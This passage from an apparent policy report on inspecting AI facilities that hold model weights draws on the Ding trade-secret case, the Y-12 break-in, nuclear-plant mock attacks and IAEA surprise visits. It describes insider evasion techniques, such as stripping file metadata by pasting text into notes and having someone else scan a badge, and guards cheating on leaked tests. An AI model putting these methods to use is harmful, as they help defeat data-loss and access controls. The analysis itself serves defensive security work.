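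The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access, using a detailed log that Microsoft charged extra for. Few if any of the other victims had bought this log. An AI facility could similarly send a copy of the enclave's traffic records to an outside party that can write its own alerts. The records would have to fit within the enclave's limit on outbound data, which should be feasible if they list only the time, size and destination of each transfer.

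### What audits achieve

These cases make audits look worse than they are, because successful audits attract less attention. The strictest payment-card scanner made the flawed shop fix 21 of the 29 detectable flaws before certifying it. Two of the nine defense contractors introduced two-factor authentication during the audit. Without the Pentagon's audit, the contracting offices would have kept trusting the contractors' signatures.

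Mitch and colleagues reach a similar view after comparing seven US systems for enforcing security rules. They conclude that such a system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and means of enforcement. When one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and security gaps become more frequent. The comparison doesn't measure how much an extra inspection would add, but it fits the Pentagon's experience. There, a clear requirement without checks left weaknesses at all nine companies, and checks without firm enforcement left one weakness open for 18 months.

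### When an approved encryptor stops being safe

An inspection finding can also become outdated even if nothing at the facility changes. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies moved up their own switch to these standards to the first half of 2027.

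The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices on every link between sites, but they don't help if both use the same weak algorithm. An inspector may have been right to approve such a link in the summer of 2026, yet the devices may need replacing before the next visit. Until someone names the affected algorithms, inspectors can't identify the unsafe devices, but they can check which ones already use the newer standards.

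Replacing a device protects only future traffic. A thief who recorded a link for months may be able to decrypt the recording later if the weakness exposes the keys. Inspectors would then need to know which models had crossed the link and whether the weights were still valuable. Each approval could list the algorithms it depends on and lapse as soon as a recognised authority withdraws one of them, so the operator has to act without waiting for the next visit.

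## The Linwei Ding case: theft by an authorised employee

Network isolation and encryption don't stop an employee who has permission to open the files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying confidential documents to a personal account despite the company's guards, badge readers and logging systems. His trial in San Francisco in January 2026 produced an unusually full public record of how he did it.

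The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) charges Ding with stealing seven categories of trade secret, which concern Google's AI chips and machines, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. Prosecutors did not charge him with stealing model weights, but the checks on staff that he got past are largely the same ones that would protect weights.

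### Eleven months of uploads

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centers, so he had legitimate access to the files he took. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), his lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them.

Between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account. He first copied their contents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF. Google had software that looked for confidential files leaving the company, but it relied on details such as a document's author and original folder. A member of Google's security team testified that copying the text into a new note removed those details. The Wire China (2026), which had a reporter at the trial,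 reports that Google's systems also recorded far more activity than anyone could read, with six million uploads and downloads a day, or about two billion over the period. Ding's files made up roughly one event in two million.

Nobody could steal model weights through a notes app, as Ding did with documents, because weights run to terabytes. But a limit on outbound bandwidth would not have stopped Ding. The Wire China puts the total he took at more than 14,000 pages. At a generous 1 megabyte per page, that is 14 gigabytes, which would pass through a 1 Mbit/s link in 31 hours.

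In June 2022, weeks after the first upload, a Beijing startup offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for AI supercomputers. He did not tell Google about the job offer or his company.

### The badge in California

On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files, this time while in China. Google noticed, and a senior investigator questioned him by video on December 8. It was 1 a.m. in Beijing and the room was very dark. The investigator later testified that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had no plans to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and the investigator closed the case.

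That same day, someone scanned Ding's badge at the Google building where he worked, as the same person had on December 4 and 6. According to Bloomberg Government, the person was one of Ding's former interns, whom he had asked to make it look as though he was at work.

Google discovered the deception because an outsider told the company in late December that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on November 24. When Google learned this, Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. Google searched his upload history and found the earlier files. Its investigators also watched video from the building's entrance, which showed the colleague scanning Ding's badge. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before the flight.

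On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief meant or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on August 20 but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

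### What a visiting inspector would have seen

Inspectors visiting Ding's building in the first week of December 2023 would have correctly found that the badge readers worked, that there were guards on the campus and that most entrances had cameras. They would also have correctly found that the entry log was complete and included Ding's badge, that his file held a signed employment agreement and code of conduct, and that his access to the documents matched his job.

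Inspectors who visited only the data centers would have seen even less, because Ding used a laptop to take the files. The SL5 draft deals with this by treating any office connected to the protected network as part of the secure facility, so an inspection has to include those offices.

A badge log records where badges went, so it is good evidence that a door works and that staff use it, but only weak evidence that a particular person was in the building. A second form of identification at the door helps if it is a fingerprint or face scan. A PIN adds little, because someone who lends out a badge can lend the PIN too. Thiergart and colleagues write that the double-door vestibules in the SL5 draft prevent credential sharing, but whether they do depends on which second form of identification the operator chooses.

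Google's "Impossible Location Signal" was supposed to alert the security team when an employee's badge and login appeared in different places, as Ding's did. The company also automatically restricted network access for employees who traveled to China. Yet Ding uploaded files from China on December 2, and according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the mismatch between his badge and his laptop. An inspector who asked about badge sharing that week would probably have been told about this alarm and been reassured.

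The inspector could have tested the alarm instead. A volunteer logs in from another country while a colleague scans the volunteer's badge at the office, and the inspector waits to see whether the security team calls. The test takes a day, needs no personal data except the volunteer's, and works only if the security team doesn't know about it.

### Comparing records

Several other comparisons could have exposed Ding, at different costs to the privacy of everyone else in the building.

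| Check | What it could have shown | Personal data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Badge scans against entrance video | A colleague scanning Ding's badge | Faces and movements of everyone filmed |
| Badge scans against login locations | A laptop in China and a badge in California, unless he disguised the connection | Where each employee is while working |
| Badge scans against travel records | Ding abroad on the days of the scans | Airline or border records, which companies can't normally get |
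| Past uploads to personal accounts | More than 1,000 files | Activity on work laptops, including private files |
| Staff names against public business news | Ding as chief executive of Zhisuan | Public information only |

The last check takes little effort. The organiser of the Beijing event published a summary with Ding's biography the day after his pitch, about a month before Google learned of the pitch. However, a search like this finds only people who publicise their activities, which a spy working for a state would not do.

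Comparing a random sample of badge scans with video would probably have missed Ding. If 1,000 people enter a building each working day, a sample of 300 from a month's entries has only a 4 percent chance of including one of his three false scans. But the comparison might well have revealed other false scans. The former intern testified that it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for colleagues after Google began requiring them to return to the office. Ending that practice would have made Ding's absence harder to hide.

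The operator can compare all badge scans and logins while inspectors watch, and show them only the mismatches, with numbers in place of names. Inspectors can plant a few false scans beforehand to check that the comparison catches them. They then don't need to take the underlying data away, which matters more for an international body than for a national one. A list of employees who are in debt, often abroad or quarrelling with their managers would be very useful to an intelligence service looking for recruits, and some inspectors may come from countries with such a service.

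Personnel records raise the same problem. NIST's commentary, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, notes that disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers often precede some kinds of insider crime. It also warns that using such records could raise significant privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers. Inspectors could reasonably ask to read a small sample of files on site, without copying them and with medical and family details blacked out.

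### Two-person rules

Requiring two people to approve each copy would have been impractical for documents that thousands of engineers use every day. It is more realistic for weights, since few employees ever need to copy them out of an enclave.

The strongest version of two-person control splits a cryptographic key between two people so that neither half works alone. An inspector can ask one custodian to start an export without the other and confirm that it fails. Weaker versions depend on the second person paying attention, which an inspector can partly check in the approval log. If most approvals arrive within seconds of the request, the second person is probably not reading the requests. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. Ten custodians can form 45 pairs, so if the same two names appear on half the approvals, the facility is not rotating them.

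A two-person rule for entering a room is harder to enforce, as the NSA's experience illustrates. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets in 2013, the agency planned 40 measures against insiders. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) examined seven and found that the NSA had not fully and effectively implemented all of them. Two-person access controls were among the four that it had at least partly implemented, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017). But Motherboard reported that the inspectors also found that staff did not consistently secure server racks, even at the new data center in Utah.

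Defense One (2019) reported in July that the NSA's inspector general had found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. Burgess, a former CIA officer, describes the same finding in a later review. On-site inspection can evidently detect this failure, since inspectors kept finding it, but detection did not ensure that the NSA fixed it, even though the agency had strong reasons to do so.

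The 2016 review also could not check whether the NSA had kept its promise to reduce the number of people with special access to its systems, because the agency had no solid record of how many there had been. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler explaining this problem. AI inspectors should expect the same difficulty. On its first visit, an inspection body should therefore collect a dated list of everyone who can read or copy the weights, even if it can do little else with the list at that point.

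### Vetting and monitoring

Vetting Ding more thoroughly when he was hired would probably not have prevented the theft. He joined Google in May 2019, began talking to a Chinese recruiter in August 2020 and uploaded his first files in May 2022.

Later checks have a better chance of catching someone like Ding. The SL5 draft restricts outside jobs for staff in its upper tiers and requires them to report foreign contacts and, in the higher of those tiers, travel. Ding would presumably have lied, as he did to the investigator, but inspectors can still count the reports. If a company with hundreds of foreign-born staff has received no reports of foreign contacts in a year, its employees are ignoring the rule.

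Closed investigations are probably the most informative files to sample. A reviewer who opened Ding's file in mid-December 2023 would have found a record of a video call and a signed promise. The reviewer should then have asked whether anyone had searched his earlier uploads. Google had the logs and found the older files quickly once it looked. Asking the same question about ten closed cases would show whether the company's investigators usually accept an employee's word without checking it.

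Inspectors can also run a drill to time how long it takes for a volunteer's account, badge and laptop all to stop working. Google suspended Ding's network access about an hour after the tip, but the next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his laptop. Google locked the laptop half an hour later.

### Intentions and interviews

None of this establishes what an employee intends to do. In Ding's case, prosecutors had his private messages, his business plans and the contents of his devices, and the trial lasted 11 days. The jury concluded that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, but the judge found that no rational jury could have been sure of that, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Inspectors with half an hour and a personnel file can't expect to judge intent any better,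 so they should not certify that staff are loyal.

Inspectors can, however, learn what staff have seen. The former intern knew that Ding's badge was in California while he was not, and admitted it when Google asked. Others knew that colleagues scanned badges for one another. This would not have appeared in any written procedure, but an inspector could have asked about it in an interview without managers or company lawyers in the room.

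The value of such interviews depends on how many people know and how many will talk. Suppose 50 of a site's 500 employees know about badge sharing, and inspectors interview 30 employees at random. The inspectors have about a 96 percent chance of interviewing at least one person who knows. If only one in five of those who know would admit it, the chance of hearing about it falls to about 45 percent. For a single theft with one accomplice, the chance of interviewing the accomplice is 6 percent.

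A protected reporting channel reaches all 500 employees throughout the year, provided they trust it. An intern who depends on a manager for a job offer may not report that manager to the company, but might tell an outside body that promised to keep the intern's name secret. Inspectors then have to investigate without revealing the source. If they interview three people and then ask for one particular video, the operator can guess who talked. Interviewing 30 people and requesting several unrelated records makes the source harder to identify. The license would also have to override confidentiality agreements, or employees could breach their contracts by reporting.

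Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors should use them to decide which records to pull. Google did this with the tip about Ding's presentation in Beijing. The presentation might have had an innocent explanation, but the tip let investigators search billions of logged events for one name.

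## Guard forces at the Y-12 weapons plant and US power reactors

Google's guards had little chance of stopping Ding, who took documents out through his own laptop. Guards matter more when someone breaks into a data center to copy the weights to a drive or attach a device to the network. An inspector can count guards and fences in a morning, but it is much harder to tell whether the guards would notice an intruder and respond, as the US government has found at its nuclear weapons plants and at commercial power reactors.

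### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Its security budget for fiscal 2012 was about $150 million, and it had a reputation as one of the most secure facilities in the country. Early on July 28, 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*) cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the plant's highly enriched uranium.

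Alarms went off as the activists came in, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). An officer inside the building, next to where they entered, looked for the cause with a movable camera but did not notice that the picture showed them breaking through. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the activists beat on the wall with a hammer, officers mistook them for maintenance workers, who, the officers said, often arrived at night without warning.

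No patrol set out promptly. The first officer to arrive stayed in the car briefly to take a phone call from a supervisor, and noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. The officer did not draw a weapon and let them wander and take things out of their backpacks. The guards secured the scene only after a supervisor arrived.

### Six months without a camera

The fixed camera that covered this part of the fence had not worked for about six months. Y-12's managers had put cameras in a repair category that allowed delays, whereas Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, treated them as critical. The Department of Energy required repairs to critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. A senior contractor official at Y-12 gave the inspector general a figure of five to ten days for camera repairs, then acknowledged that this was only a goal.

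Technicians had also tested security devices only by checking that a signal arrived. A feature on one device had stopped working, and nobody knew when. The inspector general concluded that this feature would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

Managers made up for broken equipment by sending an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded. But guards often didn't learn that a camera was broken until they tried to use it. A senior security official thought this reliance on patrols, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent.

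The contractor and the federal officials at Y-12 both received a daily list of broken equipment, but neither recognized the combined effect of the failures. The federal officials also believed they could not make the contractor repair anything as long as a substitute measure was in place. Resident inspectors at AI facilities could face the same problem. Reading such a list every morning adds little if they lack the authority to demand repairs.

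A visiting inspector could have found the broken camera too. The overlap formula for random visits gives a three-day visit about a 50 percent chance of coinciding with a six-month failure, and a far smaller chance of coinciding with a lapse of a few days. Even after the repair, dated repair tickets would have shown the failure if nobody had altered them.

### Good reports before the break-in

Since at least 2010, official reports had said that Y-12's security systems worked as intended. The contractor assessed itself, the local federal office based its quarterly reports on those assessments, and headquarters based its high ratings on those reports. Headquarters therefore had several favorable documents but only one source, the company under review. An inspector at an AI facility could easily make the same mistake by counting an internal audit, a board report and a certificate as three pieces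 of evidence when the second and third rely on the first.

In May 2012, the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security found that Y-12's systems were highly likely to detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this, but pointed out that the review covered only the alarm system. The finding was probably correct, since the alarms went off in July.

The failure came in the steps after the alarm. If alarms detect 95 percent of intruders, guards correctly identify the cause of half the alarms, and patrols stop 80 percent of the intruders whom guards identify, the site stops only 38 percent of intruders, but an inspector who tested only the alarms would report a 95 percent detection rate.

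Y-12 also divided these steps between companies. One contractor ran the alarms and cameras, while another employed the guards. An AI company that rents its building or hires a guard firm would split the work in a similar way, so inspectors should trace one alarm from sensor to patrol and question each company involved.

### Guards who had seen the test

The Department of Energy also tests its guards with mock attacks, which cost $50,000 to $85,000 each at Y-12 in the early 2000s. On June 26, 2003, Y-12's guards won all four of these tests, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The results made the federal site manager suspicious. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), by the department's Office of Inspector General, found that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before the tests. Both denied that this had affected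 their actions. The inspector general considered the results tainted and advised against relying on them.

The inspector general then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating dating back to the mid-1980s at Oak Ridge, the wider site that includes Y-12. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the mock attackers would choose, replaced weaker guards with stronger ones, and kept six or seven extra armed guards ready. Guards wore laser equipment that registered simulated hits, and some had allegedly removed the batteries or covered the sensors with tape or mud. The inspector general found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them, and the two employees accused of involvement denied it.

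A month after the 2012 break-in, the Department of Energy sent a team to inspect Y-12's guards. Late on August 29, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him. The department's Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that many captains, lieutenants and officers had received the test in advance, with the answers.

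The inspection team had sent the test by encrypted email to a few trusted people to check for accuracy. One of them passed it to the guard company, where supervisors circulated it as a study aid. One supervisor's email warned against officers having the questions "in hand during an audit". The guard company's staff all said they had not meant to cheat, which the inspector general found hard to believe.

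Part of the cause was that federal officials often knew too little about guard operations to check the questions, so the inspection team asked the contractor to check them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons plants, disagreed and blamed one contractor official for abusing the team's trust. An international body could easily end up in the same position. If its inspectors know too little about data centers to write a test without help, they will have to show it to the company they are testing.

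### The attack a reactor must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, tests their guards with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. The attackers must match the "design basis threat", an official description of the attack a plant must be able to withstand. The details are secret, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2006 that they include the number of attackers, their weapons, the weight they can carry, the size of a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2007 revision added attacks by several teams from several directions.

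The plant only has to stop attackers from destroying the equipment that prevents a release of radiation, not defeat them. There are also limits on the weapons it must defend against. NRC's commissioners removed two weapons that their staff had proposed adding to the list, even though the staff had strong intelligence to support them. One commissioner considered the weapons typical of an enemy state, against which private plants need not defend. Another first wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope with them. GAO criticized the commission for having no explicit criteria for such decisions. Guards who pass the test have therefore shown that they can handle the attack the regulator chose, which may be weaker than the one intelligence analysts expect.

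### How a mock assault works

The NRC tested each plant about once every eight years before the September 11, 2001 attacks. Federal law has required a test at least every three years since 2005.

An inspection includes two separate weeks on site. In the first, inspectors tour the plant, study its defense plan and play through attacks on a model of the site. Active-duty special operations troops then help them design scenarios that target possible weaknesses. The mock attackers work out the details, and the plant receives the finished plan so that it can prepare the referees and simulations. The NRC allows two weeks for this before the exercise, and will allow three from 2027. The plant can also use this time to object to anything it considers unrealistic.

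In the second week, the mock attackers try to reach a set of vital equipment and pretend to destroy it. Both sides use laser equipment and blank ammunition. A second guard force protects the plant against real attackers throughout the exercise.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025, when inspectors ran 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel facility.

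| Result | Meaning | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the equipment | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" some of the equipment but not the complete set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The guards failed to protect the equipment | 2 |
| Indeterminate | A problem with the exercise prevented a verdict | 0 |

Eight exercises from 2018 to 2025 were ineffective, meaning the mock attackers won, with no more than two in any year. The NRC classed the resulting findings as having "very low" security significance, so someone who read only the ratings would not learn that the attackers had won. An international body should publish the outcome of each exercise, or at least report it to its members.

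These exercises can reveal weaknesses that a tour would miss. At one plant GAO observed in 2005 or earlier, mock attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although problems with the laser equipment made those two results uncertain. The plant's cameras, barriers and bullet-resistant posts had looked impressive and resembled those at other plants. The owner said it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the plant passed a second inspection.

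A plant can also pass by luck. Guards who would lose one attack in three still have a 67 percent chance of winning a single exercise and a 44 percent chance of winning two in a row. NRC cut the exercises it runs at each plant from three to two, and in January 2026 to one. Its staff wanted to return to two, partly because one exercise may end quickly and involve few of the guards, but the commissioners refused.

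### Weeks of notice

GAO found in 2006 that plants learned the date of a mock attack 8 to 12 weeks ahead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #151* later put the notice at about six weeks. Danielle Brian of the watchdog group POGO argued in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that such notice gives guards ample time to prepare and leaves out the surprise of a real attack. GAO also noticed that the attackers usually struck soon after the exercise period opened, so guards could guess roughly when to expect them.

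NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* replies that plants need notice for safety and logistics, and to organize two sets of officers. These are good reasons to announce the date, because a plant can't assemble a second guard force overnight and it is dangerous to surprise guards who carry loaded weapons. But they don't explain why the mock attack should start at a predictable hour. The referees need to know the scenario in advance, but every additional person who knows it could tell the guards. During a safety tour, GAO saw an employee make a gesture that may have revealed that night's targets.

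Announced tests can still reveal weaknesses. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman 2026) reports that by 1998, mock attackers had won at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened their defenses beforehand. Lyman, a longtime critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, puts the recent failure rate at about 5 to 10 percent of plants a year. A failure after weeks of preparation is strong evidence of a weakness that the plant could not easily fix, but a pass is weaker evidence of good security because the guards may have been better prepared than on an ordinary night.

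### Letting plants run their own exercises

Reactor owners will soon have more control over these tests. In April 2026, NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) approved a larger role for owners in writing the scenarios. After the current round of inspections ends in 2028, NRC is to stop running the exercises and instead observe one that the plant conducts. NRC staff must present a plan for this change by June 2028.

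NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". In NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff argued that the labels had created a win-or-lose attitude and disputes over planning. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), an NRC official said that owners know their plants best and can make the scenarios more realistic, while NRC will still choose the target.

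Lyman objects that owners could bias the exercises in their own favor and calls the change legally dubious, because the law requires the NRC to guard against conflicts of interest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compares the planned exercises to professional wrestling.

The official's argument has some merit, because owners know where their plants are weak and guards have less reason to cheat in an unscored exercise. But an owner has little reason to write a scenario that its guards would lose. At Y-12 in 2003, the guard company helped plan the tests its own employees took, and the inspector general asked the department to reconsider that arrangement. An unscored exercise would also be of little use to a licensing body, which has to decide whether a facility may operate. That body could let operators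 run unscored exercises for training and keep a scored one for its own decision.

### Checking guards at a data center

Inspectors at an AI facility can check a lot about the guards without staging an attack, and the Oak Ridge cases suggest what to look for.

| Item | What inspectors can do | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Visit each one, including at night, and check what the guard can see | Guards are more alert while inspectors are on site |
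| Staffing | Compare rosters for randomly chosen past nights with badge and payroll records | The operator brings in extra guards for the visit |
| Training | Pick guards at random and have them carry out a task | Guards have signed for training they never received |
| Cameras and alarms | Try every feature and read the dates on repair tickets | A picture arrives although another feature has failed |
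| Response | Set off an alarm, time the guards and watch what they do | A guard arrives on time but doesn't get out of the car |

In a 2005 report on Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found signatures for refresher training that guards had not received. Observing a practical trial is more informative than checking signatures. When the inspector general observed dog teams at several of the department's sites, half the teams failed to find explosives.

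Inspectors may be able to test every camera instead of a sample. If a facility has 200 cameras and each takes five minutes to check, one person can test them all in about 17 hours. A sample could easily miss the one faulty camera that covers a thief's route. If time is short, inspectors should start with the cameras around the Weight Enclave and its entrances.

Inspectors should also read the alarm history, which shows how many alarms each shift receives and how quickly guards dismiss them. Guards who usually silence an alarm within two seconds are not looking at the camera first. Inspectors should ask for a list of everything broken that day and mark it on a floor plan, because five broken cameras in a row leave an unwatched path to the building, while five scattered around the site may not matter much.

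Exit searches are especially suitable for performance tests because inspectors can easily repeat them many times, whereas no facility could stage 30 mock assaults. In each test, a volunteer tries to leave with a hidden drive that contains random data. If guards find the drive in all of 30 attempts, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that the guards would miss fewer than one in ten such drives. The volunteers and hiding places should vary, or the guards will soon recognise the test.

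### Staging an attack on a data center

Inspectors have to specify the attacker before they can judge whether guards would stop an attack. RAND's security levels give the attacker's headcount and budget, but not how many people would physically attack the site or what they would carry. An international body would need its own specification, known as a design basis threat. Member governments would probably argue about it, as American companies argued with the NRC over the cost of defending against particular weapons.

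The NRC's exclusion of enemy states from the threats a plant must defend against would also be a problem for AI, because SL5 is meant to stop theft by foreign states. Private guards could not hold off a foreign army, but a state would probably prefer a quiet theft to an armed raid. A small group trying to get in and out unseen may therefore be a more realistic test than a commando assault, and the Y-12 activists showed how far such a group can get.

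The rules for winning the exercise would differ from those at a reactor, where attackers succeed once they destroy the equipment. Someone stealing a drive must reach the storage, stay long enough to copy the weights and get out. GAO noted a similar difference between sabotaging a reactor and stealing material for a nuclear weapon. An intruder who attaches a transmitter or a cable may not need to carry anything out, so the exercise should count an unnoticed entry as a defeat for the guards. If the guards catch the intruder inside, they should also have to find out what the intruder touched.

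The mock attackers should not depend on the company they are testing. Full independence is difficult even for the NRC. The industry's trade association and reactor owners manage its two mock attack teams, although NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise them. An international body might have to use the host country's armed forces, since few governments would let foreigners rehearse a raid on an important facility. The inspectors could still choose the target and starting time, and watch the exercise.

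Keeping the scenario secret depends mainly on telling few people. If each person who knows it has a 2 percent chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is 64 percent with 50 people and about 10 percent with five. The Department of Energy's assessment teams choose from a catalog of approved scenarios for each site. An international body could likewise prepare several and draw one at random shortly before the exercise, so that a leaked scenario would probably not be the one used. It could also record a prediction of the result beforehand and investigate if the guards do much better than expected, since the leak at Y-12 in 2003 was exposed when the guards unexpectedly won every test.

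## Notice and timing: nuclear safeguards visits and three measured comparisons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian uranium or plutonium to make them. Its inspectors can enter one of the most secretive kinds of nuclear plant about two hours after asking, whereas reactor owners in the United States learn the date of a mock attack weeks ahead. IAEA inspectors can't be everywhere, so the agency reserves surprise inspections for places where scheduled visits or cameras would not be enough.

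### Visits, seals and cameras

Enrichment plants are the best example of how the IAEA combines its methods. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and reactor fuel typically needs up to about 5 percent. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which are connected by pipes into groups called cascades. The same centrifuges can make material for bombs if the pipes are connected differently.

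When a country decides to build such a plant, it must send the IAEA provisional design information. According to the IAEA, inspectors may visit before builders pour the concrete. They later walk through the building with detailed plans and look for features the plans don't show. Once the plant is running, several kinds of visit overlap. The figures below come from *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009).

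| Visit | Notice | How often | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design verification | Scheduled | Up to monthly during construction, then periodically | Compare the building with its plans |
| Physical inventory | Scheduled | At least once a year | Verify all the uranium; up to ten inspectors for five working days |
| Interim inspection | Scheduled | Monthly | Check cylinders entering and leaving |
| Short-notice random inspection | Short | 3 to 6 times a year, as an alternative to monthly visits | The same, on days the operator can't plan for |
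| Limited-frequency unannounced access | About 2 hours | 4 to 14 times a year | Look for changes in the cascade hall |
| Complementary access | 2 hours if combined with another visit, otherwise 24 | As needed, in countries that have accepted it | Look for undeclared activity anywhere on the site |

Short-notice inspections work best with a "mailbox", an electronic file in which the operator regularly records what it has received, moved and shipped. Inspectors then arrive at random times and compare the plant with entries that the operator made before it knew they were coming. The IAEA notes that this can achieve the same coverage with fewer days of inspection. An AI company could file a daily list of all checkpoints, open ports at the Weight Enclave's boundary and drives that left the building. A false entry would then be a violation, even if the company corrected the fault before inspectors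 reached it.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras and on seals, which inspectors put on the cylinders of uranium they have measured. The cameras have tamper-indicating cases and backup batteries, and some send images or status reports to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. This equipment matters because visits are infrequent. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the agency's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility.

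The IAEA sets its inspection timetable partly by how quickly a state that cheats could get material for a bomb. At an enrichment plant, it aims to detect the diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month, and 75 kilograms in natural, depleted or low-enriched form within a year. Inspections can't be timed this way for model weights, because a thief with a fast network connection can copy them in less than a minute. Inspectors at an AI facility therefore have to look for persistent weaknesses that make theft possible.

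### Two hours' notice in the cascade hall

Operators of enrichment plants usually refuse to have IAEA cameras in their cascade halls because the centrifuge technology is secret. As a compromise, they allow limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors notify the national authorities and normally enter the hall within two hours. They compare what they see with reference photographs, looking for new pipes or for equipment that could feed in or take out uranium. They can also measure the gas through the pipe wall and wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium.

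Two hours' notice gives the operator time to organize escorts and put away anything secret. It probably isn't enough time to restore the original piping of a converted cascade, and traces of uranium may remain even if the operator manages it. Unannounced access therefore relies on the violation being slow to undo.

During an unannounced inspection of Iran's Fordow enrichment plant on January 21, 2023, inspectors found that Iran had changed the connection between two clusters of centrifuges without declaring it, according to Dawn's *IAEA accuses Tehran of ‘changing enrichment setup’* (2023). The clusters were enriching uranium to up to 60 percent. Samples taken the next day contained uranium enriched to 84 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency*.

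However, some countries don't allow unannounced access at night, at weekends or on holidays. If access is limited to a 40-hour working week, an operator knows that there will be no unannounced visits during the other 76 percent of the week. An AI inspection body should refuse such a limit, because a data center runs around the clock and a thief would probably prefer to act at night.

Visits may also be too infrequent. Even 14 a year leave an average of 26 days between them. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) calculated that an operator who re-piped one-eighth of a plant large enough to fuel about 30 reactors could make enough weapons-grade uranium for about 17 bombs in a month, if the plant had ten days of ordinary product in stock. The calculation is simplified and leaves out the time needed for re-piping, but it shows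 why Goldston and colleagues want instruments that monitor the pipes between visits.

The operator could get around some of these instruments by reporting that part of the plant was shut for maintenance. If this happened often, the IAEA would find it onerous to send someone each time, so Goldston and colleagues propose additional sensors and seals that would reveal re-piping directly. The operator of an AI facility could give the same excuse whenever technicians worked on the outbound limit, and hardware failures would often make such work necessary. The operator could be required to announce maintenance at the Weight Enclave's boundary in advance and carry it out in front of an inspector or a camera.

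False alarms would limit such a system. Goldston and colleagues' example plant would have 24 instruments measuring enrichment. If each gave one false alarm a year and every alarm led to a visit, inspectors would make 24 unnecessary visits a year, more than the 14 unannounced visits at the top of the current range.

### Shielding secrets from inspectors

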